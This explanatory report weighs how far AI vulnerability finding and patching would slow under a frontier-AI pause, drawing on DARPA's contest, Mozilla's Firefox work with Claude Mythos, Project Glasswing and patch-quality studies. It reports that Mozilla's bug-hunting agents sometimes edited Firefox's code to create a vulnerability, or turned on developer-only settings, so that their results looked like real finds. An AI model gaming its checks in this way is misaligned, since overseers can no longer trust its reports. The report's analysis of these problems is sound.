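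The 45-minute average probably leaves out the time spent searching. Zhang and colleagues found that the average patch arrived 24% of the way through its challenge, which is 86 minutes in a six-hour challenge and almost three hours in a twelve-hour one.

DARPA's best-known figure, about $152, is the average cost of a successful task, not of fixing a flaw. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* counts each proof, patch, judgement on a warning and link between findings as a separate success. It puts total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of different flaws. The count presumably includes repeated proofs of the same flaw.

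The systems patched 54 flaws, 43 planted and 11 real, so the same $359,000 works out to about $6,600 per flaw. That overstates the cost for a single system, because seven teams were doing the same work. Theori spent about $1,600 per accurate patch and Team Atlanta about $3,300. None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems.

### The real flaws

The copied projects also contained flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 of these in August 2025, six in C code and twelve in Java, and the systems produced 11 patches for them, all in Java. Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched, and Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues before anyone reported them to maintainers.

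Many of these were not very dangerous. Of the 15 Java flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list, 14 make a program run out of memory or out of room for nested function calls. An attacker might use such a flaw to knock a service offline, but normally couldn't use it to take control of the computer. So nearly all the real patches must have been for crashes of this kind. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library that reads Microsoft Office files, tell users to expect errors of any type when they open a document, so they don't treat such crashes as security flaws. Woeste suggests having the systems read a project's documentation before they classify something as a vulnerability.

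Some projects had fixed bugs before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this was because the teams had given the projects new harnesses, and ordinary fuzzing with those harnesses found the same bugs.

### What the contest did not test

The 86% is a share of planted flaws, and nobody knows how many real flaws remained in the same code. The planted flaws may also have been easier to find than real ones. The organisers made many of the C flaws easy for fuzzers to find because they wanted to use those flaws to test patching. A few planted flaws were backdoors marked with the word "flag", which a system only had to delete. In the challenges based on recent code changes, the sets of changes that contained a planted flaw were at most about 1,400 lines long, while one set without any was over a million lines long.

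The organisers also supplied harnesses for the scored challenges, so the systems did not have to write their own. Five further challenges, one based on OpenSSL, came without harnesses, and the organisers did not score them. The contest therefore provides little evidence about software that nobody has prepared for fuzzing. It also covered only flaws that a harness could expose. Special checks detected some flaws other than crashes, such as those that let an attacker run commands through a Java program, but they would not have caught a hospital website that shows patients each other's records.

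The automatic checks on patches were weak too. They confirmed that the patched program compiled, no longer failed on the known inputs and passed the project's own tests. In Zhang and colleagues' later experiment, two people read the patches that had passed and rejected 20 of the 53 written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 26 of the 57 written by the other agent. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but miscoloured pixels at the edge of the picture. Others stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing the mistake that caused it.

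The finalists' own patches were mostly more reliable than this, but wrong patches were still common. The organisers had people assess the patches after the contest. Teams submitted eight incorrect links between findings, and seven of them failed because the patch was bad. The systems that did better tended to test each patch against several inputs, fuzz the patched program for a few minutes, or ask a model to criticise the repair. Teams can do all of this with existing models.

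The contest did not require maintainers to accept the patches or users to install them. The planted flaws existed only in the organisers' copies of the software, so users had nothing to install for those.

### From the contest to real software

DARPA and ARPA-H then offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. By the time this programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The outlet doesn't say how many of the 83 had fixes.

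Two teams have published partial answers. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance*, from the team that came fourth, lists 62 vulnerabilities found in 26 projects since the contest. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, with nine fixed and fixes for eight more in progress. Together, that is 45 fixed out of 87, or about half. Because 87 is more than the prize programme's 83, the tallies must include some work outside it and can't supply its missing total. Neither tally shows how many computers received the fixes, or how often maintainers used a patch the system had written.

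Half is a much better rate than the under 1% reported for Mythos by June 2026, but the Mythos flaws were newer and far more numerous. Small batches are easier for maintainers to handle. People at Ada Logics also reproduced the contest's findings before reporting them, and two open-source security organisations, OSTIF and OpenSSF, plan to keep checking reports and patches before they reach a project.

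OpenSSF, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts FuzzingBrain and OSS-CRS, two of the tools that came out of the contest. OSS-CRS is a framework for running systems like FuzzingBrain, and Team Atlanta has used it for its recent searches. Theori sells its system under the name Xint and also uses it on open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025) released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop. The company now works mostly on open-source software, and it also works with the American health department to search medical devices for flaws.

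The teams had to change their systems for this work. Maintainers need readable reports, which the contest's scoring program did not require. Medical device software often comes only as machine code, without the source code that the contest supplied, so Trail of Bits built a new system for it.

Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the tools. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his firm had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some don't understand how such a system would work on their equipment, some think their own security staff are enough, and others are interested but can't get permission. A more capable model would not remove any of these obstacles. Infrastructure companies may still benefit indirectly, because their suppliers build products from the open-source code that the teams are searching.

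### What these results imply for a pause

The finalists relied mainly on commercial models available by June 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. If a pause began today, defenders could still use more capable models than these, as well as the finalists' own systems, because all seven teams had to publish their code. The contest therefore gives a low estimate of what defenders could do during a pause. Trail of Bits came second without using the most expensive reasoning models. Its engineers believed cheaper ones were good enough for work broken into small, well-defined tasks.

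The teams could also have used language models more heavily, since five of the seven spent less than a quarter of their allowance for them. The two simple agents later fixed nine of the 20 planted flaws that no finalist had patched. With the 43 that the finalists patched, that makes 52 of the 63 that models from the first half of 2025 were enough to fix, at least when an agent had an input that triggered the flaw.

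The finalists and both simple agents all failed to fix the same seven Java flaws. Four were endless loops, which give an agent little information because the program never reaches a crash that would point to the faulty line. Better models might fix these flaws, but Zhang and colleagues think that doing so will probably require specialised repair tools for particular kinds of flaw. Engineers could build those tools during a pause.

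The published systems need a language model, and almost all the teams rented theirs from AI companies. Only one finalist ran a model it had adapted itself, and it used that model only to help write patches. If a pause also led companies to withdraw existing models or restrict their use for security work, the teams would have to rebuild their systems around models they could run themselves, a setup the contest barely tested.

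## How much more each new model finds

A pause on frontier AI would delay the discovery of flaws only if the next models would find more than people can find with current models. DARPA's contest did not measure that difference, because the teams changed their tools along with their models. The closest to a direct comparison comes from Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, where two Claude models searched the same code within a few months of each other.

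### Firefox before and after Mythos

Early in 2026, Anthropic's researchers spent two weeks searching Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. They started with the part of the browser that runs web pages' JavaScript code, and after twenty minutes the model reported a real memory error there. According to Anthropic, they scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed most of the reported problems in Firefox 148. It then searched with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and in April, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found in that search.

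| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Main release with the fixes | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
| Vulnerabilities found | 22 | 271 |
| High severity | 14 (64%) | 180 (66%) |
| Who ran the search | Anthropic | Mozilla |

The total rose twelvefold while the share of severe flaws stayed about the same, so the increase did not come from trivial bugs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* had suggested that trivial bugs might explain the increase, because only three CVEs in the official list of fixes were credited to Claude. In May, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explained that Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find under a few shared CVEs, one of which covered 154 bugs. It also reported that 180 of the 271 bugs were rated high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

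A high rating from Mozilla means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and generally doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. One such flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser handles each web page inside a sandbox, a process with very limited rights, and an attacker needs another flaw to escape it. Several of the flaws Mozilla has described let an attacker escape the sandbox, and fuzzers seldom find flaws of that kind. Another, which fuzzers had missed for years, resembles the mistake in the hypothetical image library. A web page that adds more than 65,535 rows to a table in a certain way overflows a 16-bit number.

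### How much of the gain came from the model

Mozilla changed both its model and its methods between the two searches. After fixing the flaws that Anthropic had reported, its engineers built their own search system on top of their existing fuzzing equipment. *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026) describes how it works. A language model scores each source file on how likely it is to contain a memory error and on how easily a web page could reach it. An agent then receives a high-scoring file and is told that there is a security bug somewhere in it. The agent writes web pages meant to trigger the bug and opens them in a copy of Firefox fitted with AddressSanitizer. If nothing crashes, it tries again, and it needed fourteen tries for one 15-year-old flaw.

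A separate agent then looks for cheating. The bug-hunting agents had sometimes edited Firefox's code to create a vulnerability or switched on settings that only developers use.

Mozilla first ran this system with Opus 4.6 and found what it calls an impressive number of previously unknown vulnerabilities. It hasn't said how many, and a fair comparison needs that number. Brian Grinstead, the Mozilla engineer who presented the work on a podcast, divides the credit between model and system close to 50-50, according to *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox* in Lenny's Newsletter. If an even split means that each multiplied the result by the same factor, that factor is about 3.5, since 3.5 × 3.5 is roughly 12. This estimate rests on an informal judgement, so it is weak evidence.

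Mozilla's figures for April allow another rough estimate. It fixed 423 security bugs that month. Besides the 271 from Mythos Preview, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but went into other releases, and about a third came from the same system running other models. So the system produced roughly 308 fixes with Mythos and 37 with other models, a ratio of about eight to one. Mozilla probably gave Mythos most of the computing time once it had access, which would inflate the ratio. But the older models ran first and may have found the easier bugs, which would lower it.

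The CyberGym benchmark gives a cleaner comparison between an earlier pair of models, though on much less realistic work. It mainly tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source projects, but models sometimes find new ones along the way. Claude Sonnet 4 found new ones about 2% of the time and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, about 5%, according to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better*. With repeated tries, Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in more than a third of the projects. The newer model's rate was thus about 2.5 times its predecessor's, and repeated tries multiplied that rate by more than six. Repeated tries cost money, though, and they don't help with a flaw that the model has no chance of recognising.

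Judging by these figures, all from Anthropic or its partners, a new model finds perhaps two to four times as much as the previous one with the same tools and effort. The step to Mythos may have been larger, but it was probably less than twelvefold, because some of the Firefox gain must be due to Mozilla's engineers.

Defenders could keep improving their tools during a pause, but good tools don't make the next model less useful. Mozilla found that switching models was trivial once it had built its system, and that a better model improved every stage of the search, from suspecting a bug to writing a test that proves the bug exists. An organisation with a good system therefore loses more when a new model is delayed than one that has never searched its code.

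### Project Glasswing's totals

Firefox is one program, and Project Glasswing covers many more, but its results are less useful for comparing models. The project began with about 50 organisations and added 150 in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

After the first month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the original partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought that Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. That comparison is presumably with each partner's previous methods, which for some may not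 have included AI.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By late May Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities there and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202:

| Result of the check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real, and still rated high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

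So when Mythos reported a serious flaw, the flaw was nearly always real, but Mythos overstated the severity of about three in ten of the real ones. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and expected nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes that unchecked findings are serious as often as checked ones. Nobody outside Anthropic had yet reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidates, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

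One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine, so a fake bank site would have looked real. Like the go-jose flaws, it doesn't cause a crash.

By November the share judged real had risen to 94.2% of 6,376 reviewed findings, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who went through Anthropic's public list of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Of the 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn, or 28% together.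 That list covers a different set of findings from the 6,376 reviewed, so the 28% can't be subtracted from the 94.2%, but it does mean that the number of separate new flaws is well below the number of findings judged real.

Maintainers can also disagree with the reviewers. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a tool and library that a huge number of programs use to transfer data. By November he had analysed 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic had sent him. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were low severity. Anthropic had by then sent thousands of unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them in bulk, and his may have been among them. If so, the gap between his results and the 94.2% shows how much the outside firms' filtering helps. Curl has also been searched unusually thoroughly, so it has fewer easy flaws left to find.

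The largest total comes from a survey that Anthropic published in October. Its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA, and Anthropic's own scanning had added 5,500. More than 33,000 of these, about a quarter, had so far been rated high or critical. That share is close to Cloudflare's one fifth and far below Firefox's two thirds, partly because organisations rate severity differently.

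Only 33 organisations supplied the survey data, according to Punto Informatico, so they averaged about 3,900 flaws each. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. If that refers to the roughly 200 organisations in the programme, the other 167 or so would need to have found about 3,100 each. The multiplier is a guess, because most of those others joined only in June, and the organisations that answered the survey may well be the ones that had the most to report.

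### Who can check the numbers

Almost all of these totals come from Anthropic, which sells the models, or from partners with early access to them. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and the refusal to release details a big problem (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Anthropic has good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws. It has since published a hash for each finding on its list. A hash is a code computed from the report's contents, which outsiders can use later to confirm that the report hasn't changed. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, and the survey of partners has no such safeguard. In September, VulnCheck still found that Anthropic's published figures did not reconcile.

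Schneier went further and wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. One of his readers fairly replied that he couldn't know this either without the missing data. Mozilla, which had used both models, reported that the newer one was better at finding bugs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also saw one of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. AISI mostly tests how well models attack systems, though, so its results support Anthropic's claim only indirectly.

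It is still unclear whether newer models find more per search than Mythos Preview did. In August Anthropic made Mythos Preview's successor available to more defenders (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026), and in October it added Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to its programme for security professionals. Anthropic's dashboard had 37,966 candidates by 2 November, two thirds more than in May. That rise doesn't answer the question, because the dashboard pools the findings of all Claude models and Anthropic says that human checking limits how many findings it can report.

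### What older and cheaper models find

Anthropic says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Its customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Opus 4.6 found over 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested open-source software before anyone outside Anthropic had access to Mythos.

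Aisle makes the strongest claims for doing without the newest models. Its system uses models from several companies, choosing whichever does best at each task. Stanislav Fort writes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that by April the system had been credited with more than 180 CVEs in over 30 projects, and that Anthropic's models had not consistently beaten the others. Aisle later found six of 18 newly disclosed flaws in curl, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). Aisle sells a rival product, but the CVEs are public, and maintainers accepted those reports. They show that a good system finds serious flaws without Mythos, but not how many more it would find with Mythos.

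The eight cheap models that spotted Mythos's FreeBSD flaw in Aisle's test did much worse on a 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Finding it requires recognizing that the code compares two numbers incorrectly when they are about two billion apart, then tracing what happens once a list is empty. One of the eight models worked out the whole chain, and another worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, reported that the OpenBSD code was sound.

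After Aisle published these results, a reader suggested showing the models the FreeBSD code with the flaw already fixed. Aisle ran six models three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both versions. The test was hard because the fixed code is nearly identical to the broken code. Still, the false reports weaken the original result as evidence that the models could recognize the flaw, since several of them would apparently have reported one either way.

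Fort replies that the surrounding system should catch such errors, and that a cheap model can scan everything while an expensive one has to be pointed at likely places. He compares this to a thousand adequate detectives against one brilliant one. The plan is plausible for memory errors, because a system like Mozilla's can discard every suspected bug that doesn't cause a crash. It works less well for flaws like the one in wolfSSL, where a person may have to read each claim.

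The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports two studies in which small open models repeated most of the analyses that Anthropic had showcased. Fort says that Aisle's experiments, at least, don't show an open model finding and exploiting the FreeBSD flaw unaided. The missing experiment would give a cheap model all of FreeBSD, a good system and a large budget, and count the flaws it finds and the false alarms people have to sort through.

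Mythos may have improved more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn the Firefox flaws it had found into working attacks. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, and both successes were on a test version of the browser without its sandbox. Mythos Preview wrote a complete attack on FreeBSD, splitting it across 15 network messages to get around a size limit. When told about the limit, none of Aisle's models proposed splitting the attack that way, although some proposed other workarounds. Exploits help defenders judge which flaws are most urgent. But Mozilla fixes flaws without writing exploits first, so a pause that delayed better exploit-writing would hurt a team like Mozilla's less than one that delayed better searching.

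### How far open-weight models lag behind

Many defenders can't use Mythos, so it matters to them how soon an open-weight model matches it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw, exploiting one or working out what a program does without its source code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI also had models attack whole simulated networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as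 weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A defender could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which is a large advantage if repeated attempts help as much as they did on CyberGym.

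If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model of equal ability would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns against using its result to make this projection, because the April models were an unusually large jump that open developers may take longer to match. AISI's tasks also don't measure how well a model finds unknown flaws in large programs, where it has to decide for itself where to look.

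The lag between closed and open models has limited relevance to a pause. Organisations that already use the best closed models would keep them, so an open model that caught up would find few new vulnerabilities for them. But a hospital supplier or volunteer maintainer without access to those closed models would gain a great deal from it, even if no laboratory trained a better model in the meantime.

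## Writing a fix that works

Language models can also draft repairs for flaws cheaply. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the average cost of one attempt, including automatic checks, at $2.11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. Those figures exclude the work of confirming that the draft really closes the flaw and breaks nothing else.

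An automated repair usually goes through six steps:

1. Locate the cause. The agent starts from a crash report, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed, and works back to the mistake behind the failure.
2. Propose a patch.
3. Rebuild the program with the patch in it.
4. Rerun the input that caused the crash.
5. Run the project's test suite, a collection of small checks that its developers keep to confirm that existing features still work.
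6. Have a person review the patch.

If step 3, 4 or 5 fails, the agent usually gets the error message and tries again. Early systems seldom produced a working fix. Meta (2025) credits Google with pioneering the repair of crashes this way, and Google's system fixed 15% of the crashes in the company's own collection.

A patch is plausible if it passes steps 3 to 5, meaning the crash has stopped and the tests pass. It is correct only if it removes the cause of the crash and the program otherwise behaves as it should.

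### A patch that passes its tests and leaves the flaw open

In the hypothetical image library, one shared function calculates how much memory a picture needs, using the faulty 32-bit multiplication. Two functions call it, one to load the main picture in a file and the other to load the small preview stored alongside it. The attacker's file, 65,536 pixels wide and 16,385 high, crashed the function for main pictures. An agent reads the crash report and adds a check in that function to reject any picture more than 16,384 pixels high.

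A correct patch would put the 64-bit calculation and the size limit in the shared function. The two patches treat files differently:

| File (width × height) | Height check in one function | 64-bit sum in the shared function |
|---|---|---|
| The reported file, 65,536 × 16,385 | Rejected | Rejected |
| A main picture, 131,072 × 8,193 | Writes outside its memory | Rejected |
| A preview, 65,536 × 16,385 | Writes outside its memory | Rejected |
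| A harmless tall picture, 1,000 × 20,000 | Rejected | Opens normally |

The image in the second file is short enough to pass the height check, but its size still overflows the 32-bit number, leaving room for only one row of pixels. The preview never goes through the check. Neither rerunning the reported file nor running a test suite of ordinary photographs would reveal either problem.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes a real patch with the same fault, for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a Ruby program passes 15 or more values to a function, mruby's compiler should bundle them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes left 15 values separate, and another part of mruby then treated the first value as the list. The agent added a check where mruby crashed. This protected one operation on text, but a similar operation on arrays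 still read outside its memory. If the first value happened to be a list, the check accepted it and mruby continued with the wrong data without crashing.

Other patches reject valid input. PHP's range() function, which builds a list running from one value to another, crashed when a program gave it a number and an empty list. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares two ways to stop the crash. Both pass PHP's older tests, but one also rejects a number paired with a digit stored as text, which is valid in PHP, so installing it could break working websites.

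### How many plausible patches are wrong

PatchBench contains 213 repair tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions in the crash report, so patching the place where the program crashed will usually be wrong. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and altered the code around it. On an older set of public flaws, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely resembled the developers' original fixes, which suggests that the models were partly relying on memorized answers.

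The best three of the 11 agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of tasks. When Shen and colleagues tried further inputs that trigger the same flaw, the pass rate fell to between 75% and 82%. When they also checked whether the program handled harmless inputs the same way as a version with a carefully checked repair, the pass rate fell to roughly half. All 11 agents failed on 67 of the tasks, and spending more on each attempt stopped helping well below the budget limit. At least for these flaws, using existing models more heavily doesn't look like a substitute for better ones.

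Half is probably too pessimistic for an everyday flaw, since Shen and colleagues chose flaws that were hard to locate. But the habit they tested for is common. On the older set, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, changed a function from the crash report in 81% of its patches. When the developers had made their repair somewhere else, it still did so 64% of the time.

For *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's contest, gave the contest's 63 planted flaws to ten combinations of coding agent and model, then read all 630 resulting patches. The team found 145 that passed every automatic check but were still wrong. The most common fault, counted 55 times, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. In 38 cases the patch treated the symptom, for instance by enlarging a block of memory when the mistake was a miscalculated length.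 In 28 the patch addressed the right defect, but the check it added was too weak.

One remedy is to attack the patch before accepting it. *P2Patch* (2026) tested a system in which a second component, the exploiter, looks for a way around each patch that has passed. Across 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java, the exploiter found a bypass in 41% of runs. The system then used each bypass to improve the repair. On security checks not used in the repair, one measure of coverage rose from 0.78 to 0.85 and another from 0.42 to 0.63.

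### The FLAWED study

The best-known evidence against AI patches is a study by 1Password, which sells a password manager. The company published it in August 2026 to launch a research unit. The press mostly reported it as showing that half of AI patches fail, as in CyberScoop's headline *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*. FLAWED stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

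In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious vulnerabilities, including ones in the Linux kernel, Chrome and the Exim mail server. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each official fix also had to span several files, functions or routes through the code, which makes these flaws harder to fix than most.

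GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, 20 for each combination of nine prompts and three set-ups. The set-ups ranged from a single attempt to free exploration of the code, and some prompts included deliberately wrong information about the cause. The researchers removed 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, leaving 6,080 patches. The table combines 1Password's figures with the breakdown in TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

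| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed, with no unwanted change | 26.0% |
| Fixed, but the program's behaviour changed | 20.1% |
| Not fixed | 49.3% |
| Fixed, but with a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Not fixed, and with a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

More than a third of the patches in the top two rows were fragile. In Spring AI, a Java toolkit, text from a user could reach a component that runs it as code. The proper repair was to replace that component with one that has restricted powers. Both models often neutralized particular characters in the text instead, so an attacker might still be able to run code by using different characters.

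The weakest part of the study is the grading. The two models graded their own patches and each other's. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a furious blog post that quotes the original paper closely, these grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The answer key for Linux was the official fix, which contained a mistake that the kernel's developers corrected in their next change. The graders had only the uncorrected version. Of the 783 Linux patches, 248 repeated the mistake, and the graders noticed it in 24 of those.

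That error made the AI patches look better than they were, but the choice of hard flaws, the cost limits and the misleading prompts made them look worse. With wrong guidance, 15% of patches were clean. With correct guidance, the figure is 31% on 1Password's revised page, while flyingpenguin cites 65% from the August version, though the two figures may not count the same thing. So 26% is not a usable estimate of how often AI patches work in general. The study does show that both models could produce convincing but incomplete repairs for difficult flaws, and that they did much worse when told the wrong cause.

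It also doesn't compare AI with human developers. The kernel's developers got their own first fix slightly wrong, so people may often fail to meet the standard for a clean patch too.

1Password gained publicity from a striking number, but some of its critics also have a stake in the dispute. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) faults the study for overlooking earlier academic work and asks for a correction or retraction. Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits, which published its own critique. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in a patching project whose repairs the study criticises, and it used to employ all three of the study's authors.

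### Whether newer models write better patches

CyberScoop points out that 1Password didn't test the newest models, such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new model writes correct patches much more often, a pause would delay fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. Two comparisons give some idea of how quickly patching improves from model to model.

Team Atlanta compared agents from February 2026 with an earlier run of Claude Code by Zhang and colleagues, which used a model about a year older on the same 63 flaws. Le and colleagues ran three Claude models with the same agent software on 112 past bugs from 84 projects. Developers often add a test when they fix a flaw, and Le and colleagues used those tests to see whether the AI's patch did what the developers had wanted. The table leaves out their middle model, Sonnet 4.5, which passed 54 of the developers' tests.

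| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta: correct patches, out of 63 | 33 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | about 45 (best 2026 combination) |
| Team Atlanta: share of plausible patches that were correct | 62% | about 80% |
| Le and colleagues: crash stopped, out of 112 | 87 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 101 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Le and colleagues: developers' test passed, out of 112 | 49 | 68 |

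Newer models wrote a little under 40% more correct patches in both comparisons, a gain that took a year in Team Atlanta's case. This is much smaller than the twofold to fourfold increase per model in the number of flaws found, though the measures aren't fully comparable because a success rate can't go above 100%.

Both comparisons have limitations. Le and colleagues and Team Atlanta each ran every set-up only once. The bugs Le and colleagues used were already public, and more of the fixes may have been in a later model's training data. A good patch can also fail a developer's test if it handles a bad input in a different but reasonable way. Team Atlanta used artificial flaws whose details were not yet fully public, so memorised fixes are a less likely explanation for its results, but Claude Code had also changed since the earlier test. Team Atlanta found that the choice of model made more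 difference than the choice of agent software, with a clear improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6.

During a pause, engineers could still get some of the improvement from existing models. Team Atlanta had an agent choose among patches from several others, and three candidates were enough to match or beat the best single agent. Giving a model better information also helps. When Le and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 a short, readable program that triggered each flaw in Go code, the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose from 42% to 48%. Showing it an opaque file that crashed a C program made no difference.

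### What human review catches, and what it costs

The usual reply is that nobody has to install a patch that a person hasn't read. Google's and Anthropic's patching tools both rely on people, in different ways.

Google's CodeMender checks its draft patches more thoroughly than the six steps require. Google DeepMind said when it announced the agent in October 2025 that CodeMender uses debuggers, fuzzers and static analysis to trace a flaw to its cause. A separate model then compares the old and new code for unintended changes, and the agent revises the patch if there are any. Google's researchers still reviewed every patch before sending it to a project. By the time of the announcement, they had contributed 72 fixes in about six months.

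Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for business customers, scans a company's code and proposes fixes. Customers used it to patch 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, a far larger number, which Anthropic attributes largely to customers repairing their own code. They could approve a change themselves instead of reporting it to a volunteer and waiting, and they presumably knew what the software was supposed to do. Anthropic did not break the total down by severity or say how many of the patches were correct. If customers approved patches because they passed a test suite, the studies above suggest that a fair number are incomplete.

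Expert review is usually reliable, according to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), but it takes too much labour for the present backlog of flaws. The reviewer has to reconstruct the cause from the crash report before judging whether the patch removes it, which is much of the work of writing the patch. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) shows how much effort patching takes. The firm cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers and gave them GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. In the first week they proposed 64 changes to 19 open-source projects, fewer than three per engineer. They were also writing reports and searching for flaws, and found hundreds of bugs, so they could have patched faster if they had done nothing else.

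Tim Jarrett of the security firm Veracode told CyberScoop that automated cross-checks would have to take over some of the code review, preferably run by a different tool from the one that wrote the code. In most cases the reviewer might then only confirm that the cross-check had passed. This would save a lot of time, but it depends on automated checks catching the kind of error they have so far missed.

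Better models reduce how much reviewers have to read, but by less than you might expect from the models' scores. A reviewer doesn't know in advance which patches are wrong, so has to examine the good ones just as carefully. At the 62% accuracy of the 2025 agent, a reviewer has to read about 160 plausible patches to end up with 100 correct ones. At 80% accuracy, the reviewer has to read 125, so a year of progress saved about a fifth of the reading.

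## From a reported flaw to an installed fix: where the work queues

Before anyone can review a patch, a program's maintainers have to read the report and decide whether the flaw is real. After the review, they have to release the fix, and users have to install it. A backlog can form at any of these steps. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was people's capacity to triage, report and repair flaws, because Mythos Preview had made finding them much easier.

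### The queue for triage

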